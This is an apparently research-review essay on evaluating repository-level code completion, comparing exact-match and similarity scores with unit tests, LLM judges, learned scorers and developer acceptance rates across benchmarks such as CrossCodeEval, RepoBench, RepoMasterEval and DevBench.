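A random line may not depend on the rest of the project. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) selected lines that do. It replaced everything each file imports from its own project with empty classes, then used a tool that checks for errors without running the program. Wherever the tool reported an undefined name, the original line had used something defined in another file. In one example, a developer is testing a class called `CaseConverter`. Given only the current file, a model writes the wrong method name, `convert_camel_to_snake`. Given the file that defines the class as well, it correctly writes `camel_to_snake`.

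Two other large datasets choose their gaps differently. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) hides either the first line in a file that uses code from another file, a later line that does so, or a line that uses nothing from other files. *M2RC-EVAL* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) hides a random node in the syntax tree, so the gap is always a complete piece of code, such as an expression or a function definition.

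| Dataset | Test items | Languages | Gap | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | 9,928 | Python, Java, TypeScript, C# | From the cursor to the end of the statement | Exact match, edit similarity, matching names |
| RepoBench | 24,000 per language with short prompts, 36,000 with long ones | Python, Java | The next line | Exact match, edit similarity |
| M2RC-Eval | 9,000 | 18, including Rust, Haskell and HTML | A piece of the syntax tree, up to five lines | Exact match, edit similarity |
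| RTL-Repo | 1,174 | Verilog | One random line | Exact match, edit similarity |

(The RepoBench figures are for its plain completion task. Another task also makes the system find the relevant files itself.)

Scores from different papers may cover different items, even when the dataset has the same name. Ding and colleagues list 2,665 Python items, for example, but Wang and colleagues used 2,124 when they tested CARET in 2026.

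### What it would take to run the code

To run tests on a line from a real project, someone has to install the right versions of the language and every library the project uses, then build the project. If this took half an hour per project, the 5,993 projects behind M2RC-Eval's test items would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

*M2rc-Eval* (2024), an earlier version of the M2RC-Eval paper, notes that some projects also need particular hardware. In a sample prompt from Zhang and colleagues, the model must fill a gap inside a function called `test_float16_inference`, which Python skips unless the machine has a suitable graphics processor. On any other machine, a nonsensical completion would cause no failure as long as Python could still read the file.

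Getting the project to run isn't enough, because a test also has to run the missing line and check its effect. One of M2RC-Eval's items comes from a script that reads XML files and replaces accented letters with plain ones. The missing line is `parser.entity['Ouml'] = 'O'`, which replaces Ö with O. A test would catch a mistake there only if its input contained an Ö. If the missing line writes a message to a log, most tests would pass even if the model wrote nothing. And if the line belongs to a test, as in the `CaseConverter` example, a completion that makes the test check nothing would also pass.

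Many projects have few tests. None of the four datasets in the table lists working tests as a criterion for choosing projects, and avoiding contamination probably makes the shortage worse. Ding and colleagues collected their projects in September 2023 and took only those created between March and June of that year. Projects that new have had little time to build up a good set of tests. Where tests do exist, someone must first run them on the unmodified project, preferably several times, because a test that fails with the original line can't be used to judge a model's line.

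This work has to be repeated for each language, because each has its own tools for installing libraries, compiling code and running tests. Ding and colleagues needed four programs just to find undefined names in four languages. M2RC-Eval can cover 18 languages because one family of parsers handles them all and the scoring only compares text. One of them is HTML, which describes the layout of web pages and has no functions for a unit test to call.

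Running code from thousands of strangers is also risky. Installing a project can run its code, and its tests may delete files or contact outside servers, even before any model-written code is added. Isolating the code reduces the risk, but running the tests still takes time. If each test run took ten seconds, RepoBench's 36,000 Python items with long prompts would take one machine 100 hours per model, while comparing the same outputs with their references would take seconds.

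The most realistic test data would be code from developers' editors at the moment they ask for a completion. This code often can't run, because the line is half typed or calls a function that the developer hasn't written yet. It is also private, so a company would need permission to store the code around the cursor, let alone to copy the whole project to another machine and run it. Researchers therefore imitate unfinished code by deleting parts of finished code. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading*, cut 999 statements at a random character, as if the developer had paused while typing. The rest of each file is still finished, so the task is easier than in an editor if the model can see the code below the gap.

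### RepoEval: 3,200 items matched, 373 tested

Zhang and colleagues used both unit tests and similarity scores in RepoEval, the dataset they built to evaluate RepoCoder. They accepted only projects that had unit tests and more than 100 stars on GitHub, but they ran tests only for 373 function bodies. They scored the other completions, 1,600 single lines and 1,600 calls to the projects' own functions, by exact match and edit similarity.

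Running tests took a lot of time and computing power, so the function bodies came from a separate group of six small projects that were easy to install. These projects have an average of 40 Python files each, compared with 254 for the eight projects that supplied the lines and calls. The functions had to be 3 to 30 lines long and covered by existing tests. One project supplied 146 of the 373 functions.

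A pass rate of around 40% on 373 items has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice that for 1,600 items. The true uncertainty is larger, since results differ between projects and there are only six. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given only the current file, its pass rate ranged from 9.5% in one project to 31.8% in another. The tests made each result more trustworthy but narrowed the range of code covered to small projects that are easy to install and have decent tests.

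Items that are easy to produce have problems too. Lu, Fan and colleagues found six items in RepoEval where the whole answer is an indented opening brace. A developer gains almost nothing from such a completion, but it counts as much as any other line. Their own dataset avoids this by using complete statements, but it has no tests either.

### Nobody has said what the line should do

Suppose that money and computing time were no object, and every project came with a full set of working tests. There would still be no description of what the developer wanted at the cursor. In this function for an online shop, the developer has just typed `return`:

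```python
def total(items):
    price = sum(item.price for item in items)
    return
```

The completion could be `price`, `round(price, 2)` to remove fractions of a cent, or `price * 1.2` to add tax. All three work, and only the developer knows which one is right. In HumanEval, a docstring would specify the intended behavior.

A test from the finished project can rule out some of these. If the original line was `return round(price, 2)`, a test with prices of 2 and 3 would reject the version with tax but accept the version without rounding, because the total is a whole number. Such a test comes from the same project as the reference and checks for whatever the original code did, so it is still a comparison with the human answer, based on behaviour instead of text. It doesn't show whether the developer would have been happy with different behaviour.

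Lu, Fan and colleagues give an example in which the "right" next line is partly a matter of order. A class is setting up its variables, and the developer's next line was

`self._obs_pool = CachePool('obs', self._env_num)`

A large model instead proposed `self._episode_result_len = [0 for k in range(self._env_num)]`, which sets up a different variable. A developer who was still writing the class might accept this line and create the pool on the next one. But the completion fills only one line of the finished file, so the pool would be missing and any test that used it would fail, making the test as strict as exact match here.

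A smaller model got everything right except the string, where it wrote `'obs_pool'` instead of `'obs'`. If the string is only a label, the completion would pass every test, but the developer might still have to change the label to fit the project's others.

In the XML script, comparing text is better than testing. The lines above the gap handle four accented letters, and a line for é would be as sensible a continuation as one for Ö. It would also pass any test whose input contained neither letter. But another file in the same project has the same list, with Ö as the next entry. A model that reads that file can work out what the developer is doing, and exact match gives it credit for that.

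### Matching in 2026

Researchers still build and use datasets without tests, partly out of habit. Liu, Xu and McAuley took their two scores, exact match and edit similarity, from CodeXGLUE, a 2021 collection of code datasets, and so did Zhang and colleagues. Liu, Deng and colleagues took theirs from CrossCodeEval. *RTLRepoCoder* (2025) uses the same two scores on RTL-Repo's 1,174 test items. When earlier work reports only these scores, researchers have to report them too if they want to compare their results with it.

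*Green AI*, the 2026 study of the energy that code completion uses, ran tests on 1,038 completions in Python, Java and Rust from McEval, a set of small, self-contained tasks. This was easy because McEval comes with a container, a sealed environment with everything already installed. For 2,100 RepoBench items, the study used exact match and edit similarity instead. One reason it gives is comparability. Another is that resolving every project's dependencies and building it would have severely limited the study's size and made it harder to reproduce.

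They also argue that matching suits this kind of task because a model that can see the rest of the project should follow its naming conventions, and a suggestion that is nearly right can still save a developer some typing. The naming argument holds for anything defined elsewhere, since calling `convert_camel_to_snake` fails if the method is named `camel_to_snake`. It is weaker for a new variable, which could have many reasonable names.

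Wang and colleagues also use exact match as their main score for CARET, a method that samples ten completions and picks one. They concede its limits, but argue that a single statement can be written in far fewer ways than a function body. Lu, Fan and colleagues go further and use exact match to simulate a developer who accepts a completion only if it is identical to the original. Otherwise, the system calls a larger model. This simulated developer rejects `'obs_pool'` and every correct line that is worded differently from the original.

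Similarity has also moved from scoring into training. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, have a model write several completions for each gap and reward those closest to the reference. They chose edit similarity because exact matches are too rare to learn from. Its main reward is

(1 + F1 of the names) × edit similarity

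where F1 combines precision and recall for the names of variables, functions and classes. The maximum is 2. If the reference is `return a + b`, the wrong line `return a - b` has all the right names and earns 1.83. The correct line `return sum((a, b))` earns 0.90. When both turn up in the same group of samples, training pushes the model towards the wrong one. This may be rare in practice, but a later gain in exact match is weaker evidence of better code when the training itself rewarded resemblance to the reference.

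### Is a single line short enough for matching?

For single-line completions, matching is a reasonable way to compare two versions of the same system, but a poor way to measure how often a model is right.

The best support for Wang and colleagues' argument comes from their own samples, where short completions varied much less than function bodies. On line and call completions, at least eight of the ten samples were identical in roughly a quarter to a third of tasks. On 455 function bodies, all ten samples differed from one another in 96% of tasks. But this only measures agreement within one small model, which may repeat a wrong answer or produce only one of several good ones. When at least nine of the ten samples agreed, the line they agreed on matched the reference in 72–89% of tasks. The other 11–28% could be mistakes or correct alternatives, and nobody can tell which without running them.

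In CrossCodeEval, completions with all the right names often still differ from the reference. With related code from the project in its prompt, StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, produced exactly the right names in the right order for 24.77% of the Python items, but its whole completion matched the reference for only 15.72%. More than a third of the completions with the right names therefore differed in some other way, which could be a harmless pair of brackets or a plus sign that should have been a minus.

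How much a correct completion can differ from the original depends on the line. A call to a function defined elsewhere in the project can be written in few ways, because the name is fixed and the arguments usually have to be existing variables, but an error message can be worded in many ways. A random selection of lines includes both kinds, so even an excellent programmer wouldn't score 100% on exact match, and a score of 50% may be closer to the highest achievable than it looks.

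Allam makes the stronger claim that similarity is sufficient for single lines because it measures the effort of correcting them. Similarity measures how much a developer has to type, but not the effort of noticing that something is wrong. In Verilog, `q <= d;` and `q = d;` differ by one character and have an edit similarity of 0.86. The first updates `q` at the end of the current time step, while the second updates it immediately, so the next line may read a different value. A developer could spend an afternoon finding this error, even though correcting it takes one keystroke.

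In M2RC-Eval, where at least 30% of the answers have two or more lines, scores fall as the number of lines rises. Liu, Deng and colleagues conclude that longer completions are still difficult for models. That is probably true, but longer completions can also be written correctly in more ways, so exact match would fall even if the models made no more mistakes.

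## What can be done when a dataset has no tests?

When a completion dataset has no tests, researchers can either obtain some or grade the completions without running them. Obtaining tests gives more trustworthy results, and language models can now help obtain them.

### Start with the tests, then cut the gap

Most completion datasets begin with a gap and then have nothing to check it with. In *RepoMasterEval*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite order:

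1. They chose six GitHub projects, three in Python and three in TypeScript, that had at least 100 stars and whose tests all passed. Every project started after March 2023, which made it less likely that the models had seen the code.
2. They ran each project's tests and produced a coverage report, which lists the lines that ran. In one file from a project called raven, the tests ran 28 of 59 statements, including a short function on lines 14 to 16.
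3. They hid a stretch of covered code, such as those three lines. The model receives the code before and after the gap, plus up to five similar passages from other files.
4. They planted faults in the hidden code and counted how many the tests caught. The faults were of 16 kinds, such as deleting a statement or changing a comparison.
5. Where the tests missed a fault, a language model helped to draft new ones, and developers repaired the drafts that wouldn't compile. The team then repeated steps 4 and 5.

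A completion counts as correct if all the project's tests pass with it in place. The finished benchmark has 115 Python tasks and 173 TypeScript tasks. About 70% of the Python gaps are blocks of code within a function, and only 16.5% are single lines. Developers spent six person-days sorting the gaps into categories such as machine learning and front-end development. That figure doesn't include writing the tests, which may well have taken longer.

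One of the Python tasks shows why step 4 matters. The function looks up an object and, if it isn't there, has to store it and return it. The test printed in the paper checks the lookup and the returned value, but not whether the object was stored. A completion without the line `Config.graph.push_object(ca)`, which stores the object, would therefore pass. Deliberately removing that line and running the test reveals this gap, which a coverage report misses.

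In all, the team added 186 tests to the existing 1,105. The table shows the effect on the tests and on the pass rates of ten models.

| | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught, before and after | 73.6%, 84.5% | 58.0%, 68.2% |
| Code coverage, before and after | 71%, 72% | No change |
| Average fall in pass rate | 3.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Largest fall in pass rate | 5.6 points | 6.9 points |

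Wu and colleagues describe repeating the process until the tests catch essentially every planted fault, but their tests missed nearly a third of the TypeScript faults. Some of these may not change what the program does. In one project, raven, 33 new tests raised the share of faults caught from 58.3% to 97.7%, while in epic-stack, a TypeScript project, 32 new tests raised it only from 44.1% to 61.9%.

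All ten models lost points. Two tied in Python, but none overtook another in either language. The original tests were therefore good enough to rank these models, but they overestimated how often each was right. Models closer together in ability could still change rank, as the leading agents did when SWE-ABS strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

### What passing adds to matching

RepoMasterEval also gives some evidence of how often correct completions differ from the original code when the gap is shorter than a whole function, which studies of whole functions don't measure. DeepSeek-Coder-Base-33B, the best model, passed 44.9% of the Python tasks but matched the reference exactly in only 17%, so at least three in five of its passing completions differed from the reference. In TypeScript, where more of the gaps are whole functions, it passed 34.6% and matched exactly in 8%.

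Similarity ranked models about as well as in earlier studies. Wu and colleagues report Jaccard similarity, the share of tokens in either text that occur in both. On the Python tasks, 44 pairs of models had different pass rates, and in 37 of them the model with the higher pass rate also had the higher similarity. The order was reversed in five pairs, all of which included GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

GPT-4 passed only 20.0% of the Python tasks and 5.2% of the TypeScript ones, largely because it added explanations or repeated the code above the gap, which caused syntax errors. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-6.7B sometimes filled the gap and then wrote more functions. It scored 75.6% on HumanEval, compared with 47.6% for its base version, but only 32.9% on the Python gaps, compared with 40.9% for the base version. Someone choosing between the two by HumanEval score would have picked the worse completion model,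 though the difference on the Python gaps might shrink if the editor cut off the extra text.

### When an empty completion passes

*ExecRepoBench*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), covers 50 Python projects instead of three. Annotators collected or wrote tests for each project and required them to finish within two minutes. The benchmark has about 1,200 gaps, mostly expressions, statements and functions, and reports edit similarity and pass@1 side by side:

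| Model | Edit similarity | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-C, 7B | 72.1% | 44.2% |
| StarCoder, 7B | 30.3% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33B | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| Granite-Coder, 8B | 1.9% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 25.8% | 25.7% |
| CodeGemma, 2B | 24.6% | 19.6% |

The researchers trained the top model themselves, on nearly three million completion examples. Among the other models, the ranking by edit similarity often differs from the ranking by pass@1. DeepSeek-Coder is 15 points ahead of StarCoder on edit similarity but one point behind on pass@1, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Granite-Coder's completions have almost no similarity to the reference, yet they pass the tests more often than CodeGemma's.

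Granite-Coder's results may be better evidence against the tests than against edit similarity, the measure Yang and colleagues use them to criticize. On the 34 single-line gaps, the model passed the tests on 20 (58.8%), with an average edit similarity of 0.0%. A single exact copy would have raised that average to 2.9%, and almost any two lines of Python share some characters. The most likely explanation is that the model wrote nothing, or that its output was lost, and the tests passed with the line missing. A bug in the similarity calculation could also produce these numbers. If the completions were empty, a model can score roughly 29.1% by doing almost nothing, and only five of the other models in the study scored higher.

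Running the tests with the gap left empty would quickly show whether they detect missing code. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on CoderEval, a set of functions from real projects, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. In 9 of the 230 Java problems, a function with an empty body passed all the tests. In 17 more, a function that only returned a fixed value such as `null` or 0 passed. The human reference solution failed its own tests in 20 Java problems and 39 Python ones. The researchers dropped all of these problems before using the data.

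### Borrowed functions and invented ones

It takes much less work to cut gaps in code that already has tests and runs anywhere, because nobody has to install a project or write a test. Bavarian and colleagues did this with HumanEval when they developed fill-in-the-middle training. They removed part of a reference solution, asked a model to restore it, and ran the original tests on the reassembled function. Even a ten-line function provides many possible gaps, with ten single lines and 45 longer runs of consecutive lines.

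Bavarian and colleagues' 8,488 gaps provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 164 functions. A model that handles one function well can fill dozens of gaps correctly. The functions are also short, use nothing from other files and come with a docstring that states their purpose, while most code at a developer's cursor has no such docstring. *Mellum* (2025), a report on a completion model for JetBrains' editors, cautions against judging editor completions by small, fixed test suites of this kind. The gaps are still useful for checking that a model can connect the code above a gap to the code below it.

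DevBench, the set of 1,800 completion tasks from January 2026, uses invented code instead. Kumarappan and colleagues had records of more than a billion completions from Microsoft's users, but couldn't publish the users' code. They identified six kinds of situations where completions often go wrong, such as calling an unfamiliar library or continuing a pattern. Three language models then wrote 2,052 new examples, each with a gap, a reference completion and hidden tests. Of these, 89 failed to run, 41 were too similar to existing benchmarks, and human reviewers rejected 122.

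The invented programs are short and self-contained, so running one model's completions takes about 15 minutes on a laptop, while obtaining them takes 1.5 to 3 hours. But a model wrote the reference, the tests and the code around the gap, so the programs may be tidier than a real project.

Passing the tests can also require more than a developer would expect from one completion. In one C++ task, the missing code is the end of one function and all of the next, which the code below calls. Eight of the nine models finished only the first function, so their programs didn't compile. A developer might still have accepted that completion and then asked for the second function.

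### Models that build environments and write tests

The main obstacle with a large dataset of real projects is getting thousands of them to run. Agents can now do much of this work. In *SWE-Factory* (2025), one agent studies the project, another writes the instructions for building a container, and a third writes a script that runs the tests. *RepoLaunch* (2026) adds an agent that checks the finished build and sends failures back for another try. People inspected 100 builds that had passed this check and found only two incomplete.

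*EnvAgent* (2026) reports producing working containers for 66.7% to 90.7% of 54 repositories, depending on the language model used, compared with 37.0% to 51.9% for two earlier approaches. In *HerAgent*, Ye (2026) reports a 66.7% improvement over earlier methods on complex C and C++ projects, and argues that much previous work counted success too generously.

The definitions do differ a lot:

| System | What counts as success |
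|---|---|
| EnvAgent | The container builds and runs |
| Repo2Run | The testing tool can find and load the tests |
| EnvPilot | The tests run, even if they fail |
| RepoLaunch | Most tests pass, including those for core functions |
| HerAgent, highest level | The project's main program runs |

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes that Repo2Run's check never executes the body of a test, so a project can pass even if none of its tests can run. *EnvPilot* (2026) ignores failed tests because it is meant to evaluate the environment, not the project's code.

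A completion benchmark needs a stricter standard than any in the table. The tests that reach a particular gap must pass with the original code, fail when that code is missing, and give the same result every time. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, comes close by requiring, for most tasks, that the relevant tests fail before the reference change and pass after it. The researchers run the tests five times and discard any task with unstable results.

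When no existing test runs the code being evaluated, a model can try to write one. Early results on real projects were poor. In *TestGenEval*, Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) asked models to write tests for whole files from 11 large Python projects. Tests by the best model, GPT-4o, covered 35.2% of the lines and caught 18.8% of the planted faults. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 90.0% of model-written tests compiled and 80.3% ran successfully, but some of those were only placeholders, which left 72.1% fit for further analysis. The two studies used different code and measures, so the numbers don't show how much models have improved.

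A test that runs may still be wrong. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair weak benchmark tasks failed on the known correct solution. Such tests are easy to remove, since a completion dataset always has the original code to try them on. Other tests pass on the original code but fail other good completions, for example because they require the exact wording of an error message. These are harder to find and take a second correct solution or a human reader to detect.

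### Scorers that predict the test result

Grading code without running it avoids all of this work for the dataset in question. A learned scorer is a model trained to predict whether code would pass its tests. One example, CodeScore, can use the task description, the reference solution or both. As Naik notes, CodeScore needs training data with test cases, so someone still has to write and run tests for other problems.

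*Dockerless* (2026) applies the idea to changes in whole projects. During training, a larger model explores the project, generates questions about a proposed change and judges whether the change is correct. The researchers also run the real tests and keep only the examples in which the model's verdict matched the test result. A smaller model trained on these examples can then grade changes without a working environment. Its input also includes the human fix, which makes the task easier than judging the code alone.

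*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses an existing model without the special training. It prompts the model to judge whether a proposed fix means the same as the human one, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. This still compares the fix with a reference, but a model that can read code should identify `a + b` and `sum((a, b))` as equivalent, which edit similarity can't do.

It is uncertain how far such a scorer can be trusted on unfamiliar code. *Aletheia* (2026) describes even large learned scorers as brittle, because rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can change their verdict. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) adds that methods that don't run the code are sometimes affected by its style. A new model with an unusual style could therefore get the wrong score on every task, as it could with BLEU.

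### How often do LLM judges agree with the tests?

An LLM judge is a language model that a researcher asks to grade another model's output. It needs no training data and no reference. Crupi and colleagues gave eight judges a description of each CoderEval function and a candidate solution, then compared their verdicts with the test results. GPT-4-turbo did best overall:

| GPT-4-turbo as judge | Java | Python |
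|---|---|---|
| Working code it accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Failing code it accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.10 is close to useless for deciding whether a single function works.

Averaging the judge's verdicts over many programs works somewhat better, but it shrinks the differences between models. Suppose one model gets 40% of the Java problems right and another gets 60%. The judge, which accepts 72% of correct Java programs and 50% of incorrect ones, would accept 58.8% of the first model's programs and 63.2% of the second's, so a 20-point lead becomes 4.4 points. In Python it would be 2.2 points. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to estimate the true difference, but this also multiplies the random error by about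 4.5 in Java and 9 in Python. It also fails if the judge is more lenient towards one model's code than the other's.

GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and newer judges can be wrong in the opposite direction. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five judges a correct and a faulty version of each problem in HumanEval and two other sets. The judges either answered only yes or no, or also had to explain any rejection and propose a fix. These are the HumanEval results for three of them:

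| Judge | Correct code rejected: yes/no only | Correct code rejected: with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: yes/no only | Faulty code accepted: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

Asking for more detail made the judges stricter, and GPT-4o then rejected 73.2% of the correct code. A few rejections may have been deserved, since the HumanEval+ team found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, but those faults can't account for such a high rate. Across all five judges, 48.2% of the explanations for wrongly rejecting code alleged a logic error, often without giving an input that would trigger it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Invented requirements are a particular worry in code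 completion, where nobody has written the requirements down.

The strict and lenient results are compatible. Jin and Chen's faulty programs are solutions to well-known textbook problems with bugs planted in them, whereas most of Crupi and colleagues' failing programs were written by models and may look more convincing. Evaluating a code model also means judging programs written by a model, so it is closer to the second case.

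Judges have other biases too. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a judge's verdicts depend on which model is judging, the task format and the prompt's wording. Judges may also prefer code that resembles their own, or be influenced by the order in which they see two answers. Kumarappan and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in DevBench by using a judge from a different company than any of the tested models, hiding the models' names and scoring one completion at a time.

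Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates relevance and helpfulness on a combined scale of 0 to 10. It agreed well with people on a sample of 450 completions, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Yet its ranking of the models looks nothing like the ranking by tests:

| Model | pass@1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
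| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |

None of Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions passed the tests, and their average similarity to the reference was 0.00, which suggests missing or garbled output. The judge still gave them 9.26. Kumarappan and colleagues explain that code can be helpful without passing every test, which is true but can't explain these results. Either the judge gave a high score to unusable text, or it graded something other than what the tests ran.

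In the sample of 450, the judge's scores differed from the human graders' by more than two points on 50 completions. In 19 of those, the judge missed a subtle logic error, such as a loop that stopped one step early.

### When the judge is too weak

Some models are too weak to judge code at all. In Crupi and colleagues' Java test, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82% of the working programs and 79% of the failing ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. Larger judges can also struggle on harder material. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), judges choose between a good and a bad answer, and all the judges compared on code generation did substantially worse than on earlier benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the DevBench judge, scores 74.66% there, where guessing would give 50%.

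A judge that is accurate enough to evaluate a mediocre model can be too weak for a strong one. If GPT-4o graded 1,000 completions from a model that is right 95% of the time, with the same error rates as its yes/no answers on HumanEval, it would reject about 249 of the 950 correct completions and 49 of the 50 wrong ones. About five in six rejections would be mistakes, so a researcher who studied them to find the model's weaknesses would mostly be looking at the judge's errors. As the graded model improves, its remaining errors also tend to be harder to spot.

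*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compared language-model judges with checks that run the code, using simulation programs written by models. When both accepted the same share of answers, judges based on Claude Haiku, a small model, let through more wrong answers than the checks did (1.1% against 0.2% in one comparison and 3.5% against 0.1% in another). Judges based on larger models tied with the checks, but those comparisons had at most 101 cases and at most four wrong answers, too few to show that the two methods are equally good.

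The most convincing way to test a judge is on code from the model it will grade. A researcher can run the part of the dataset that is executable, compare the judge's verdicts with the results, and use the judge for the rest only if its errors are much rarer than the model's. The judge may still do worse on the rest, because projects that are easy to run tend to be small and tidy.

### Costs, and gaps that stay out of reach

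Running existing tests often takes little effort. Most of the work is in getting projects to run and checking the tests, and it has to be repeated for every new language and every new batch of projects. With a learned scorer, this work goes into preparing the training data instead. A judge takes almost no work to set up, but the researcher pays for every completion it reads and needs test results or human grades to know whether its scores are meaningful.

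Tests can't grade the code that fills a gap if they can't detect its effect. In the raven file, this rules out the 31 statements that no test ran, unless someone writes new tests. Better agents will make it possible to test more projects, but they won't help much with log messages, page layouts or half-typed code.

A judge or a learned scorer can evaluate all of these, but there is no test result to check its verdict against, so people have to grade a sample. If several completions would work, neither method can reliably identify the one the developer wanted.

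## What does the developers' acceptance rate measure?

The acceptance rate measures how often a suggestion looks worth having to the developer when it appears. Only the developer knows which completion they wanted, and pressing the tab key to accept one is the closest record we have of that. Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the code works or that the developer finishes sooner.

### From shown to kept

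Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, tracked GitHub Copilot's suggestions over four weeks in early 2022. On average, the editor detected 13,085 moments per user when a suggestion might be appropriate, and Copilot showed each user 1,872 suggestions. Each user accepted an average of 504 of them, or 27%. Of those, 329 were still unchanged after 30 seconds and 241 after ten minutes.

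Companies have defined several measures based on these stages. Suppose a developer sees ten suggestions of 50 characters each and accepts four. They undo one after ten seconds, rewrite most of another a few minutes later, and keep two. They press escape on two of the other six and type past the remaining four. In all, they type 600 characters by hand.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
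| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions / shown suggestions | 4/10 = 40% |
| Persistence rate at 30 seconds | Accepted suggestions still unchanged / accepted suggestions | 3/4 = 75% |
| Accepted and retained characters at 30 seconds | Accepted characters not reverted, summed per user | 150 |
| Ratio of completed code | Characters inserted by completion / all characters written | 200/800 = 25% |
| Dismissals | Suggestions the developer actively dismissed | 2 |
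| Strong acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions not deleted or substantially changed / shown suggestions | 2/10 = 20% |

The details differ between companies. Ziegler and colleagues also report a "fuzzy" persistence rate, which allows edits to less than a third of the suggestion. Copilot's developers count retained characters after 30 seconds and after five minutes, and cap each user's total at 35,000. JetBrains counts clicking the mouse, moving the cursor or pressing escape as cancelling a suggestion.

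### Perceived productivity

The main evidence that acceptance matters comes from a survey by Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub. They emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and asked how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." They averaged each person's answers into a perceived productivity score and compared it with that person's usage data. The introduction reports 2,631 responses, but the methods section reports 2,047 that the researchers could match to usage data, and the main correlations use about 1,780.

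| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted / shown (the acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds / shown | 0.23 |
| Accepted suggestions per hour | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes / shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds / accepted | 0.07 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes / accepted | 0.00 |

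The acceptance rate was the best single predictor of people's answers, but the correlation was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in them. Adding a second measure barely improved the prediction.

Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that persistence did worse. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the developer changes it, while a correct but obvious line saves only a few keystrokes. That is plausible, but I think the denominator explains more. The persistence rate doesn't depend on how often someone accepts suggestions, so a user who accepts two a month and keeps both scores 100%. When the researchers divided the number of mostly unchanged suggestions by the number shown instead of the number accepted, the correlation was almost as high as for acceptance.

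The survey also compares users of a single tool, so it doesn't show that changing the tool to raise its acceptance rate would make anyone feel more productive. People who like Copilot may simply accept more of its suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a developer whose faulty tab key accepted 80% of suggestions probably wouldn't benefit.

### Measured productivity

Programmers can feel more productive without finishing tasks sooner. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both perceived productivity and speed. In the study, 243 programmers had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible in a web-based editor. Some had no AI help, and the rest had either autocomplete or a chat assistant, with models of different strengths. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. The models didn't see the task description unless the programmer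 typed it in.

Programmers' acceptance of suggestions was related to how helpful they found the model, but not necessarily to their performance. The two studies are compatible because Ziegler and colleagues measured only perceptions. About 80% of the participants in the later study were students, and the tasks were short, so acceptance might be more informative in long projects, though I haven't seen good evidence that it is.

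Developers can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools in that trial are now old, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is a good reason to time developers as well as ask them.

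### Why 38% isn't necessarily better than 10%

Published acceptance rates vary widely:

| Product | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| IntelliCode Compose (Microsoft) | 10% |
| JetBrains full-line completion, C and C++ | 18% |
| CodeCompose (Meta, internal) | 22% |
| Google's internal tool, single-line suggestions | 25% |
| GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 27% |
| Google's internal tool, multi-line suggestions | 34% |
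| JetBrains full-line completion, Python | 38% |
| Ansible Lightspeed (Red Hat and IBM) | 66% |

These acceptance rates don't show which tool is better. Ansible Lightspeed, which writes configuration code for automating computer systems, makes a suggestion after the user has typed a description of the task and pressed enter. Copilot has to predict both whether the developer wants a suggestion and what it should be. The Lightspeed figure also excludes people who used the service on only one day, nearly two-thirds of its users.

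Language matters within a single product. In *Full Line Code Completion*, Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues (2024) describe a JetBrains feature that completes the current line on the developer's own computer. They ran A/B experiments in which some users had this feature and others had only the editor's standard completion, which suggests one name at a time:

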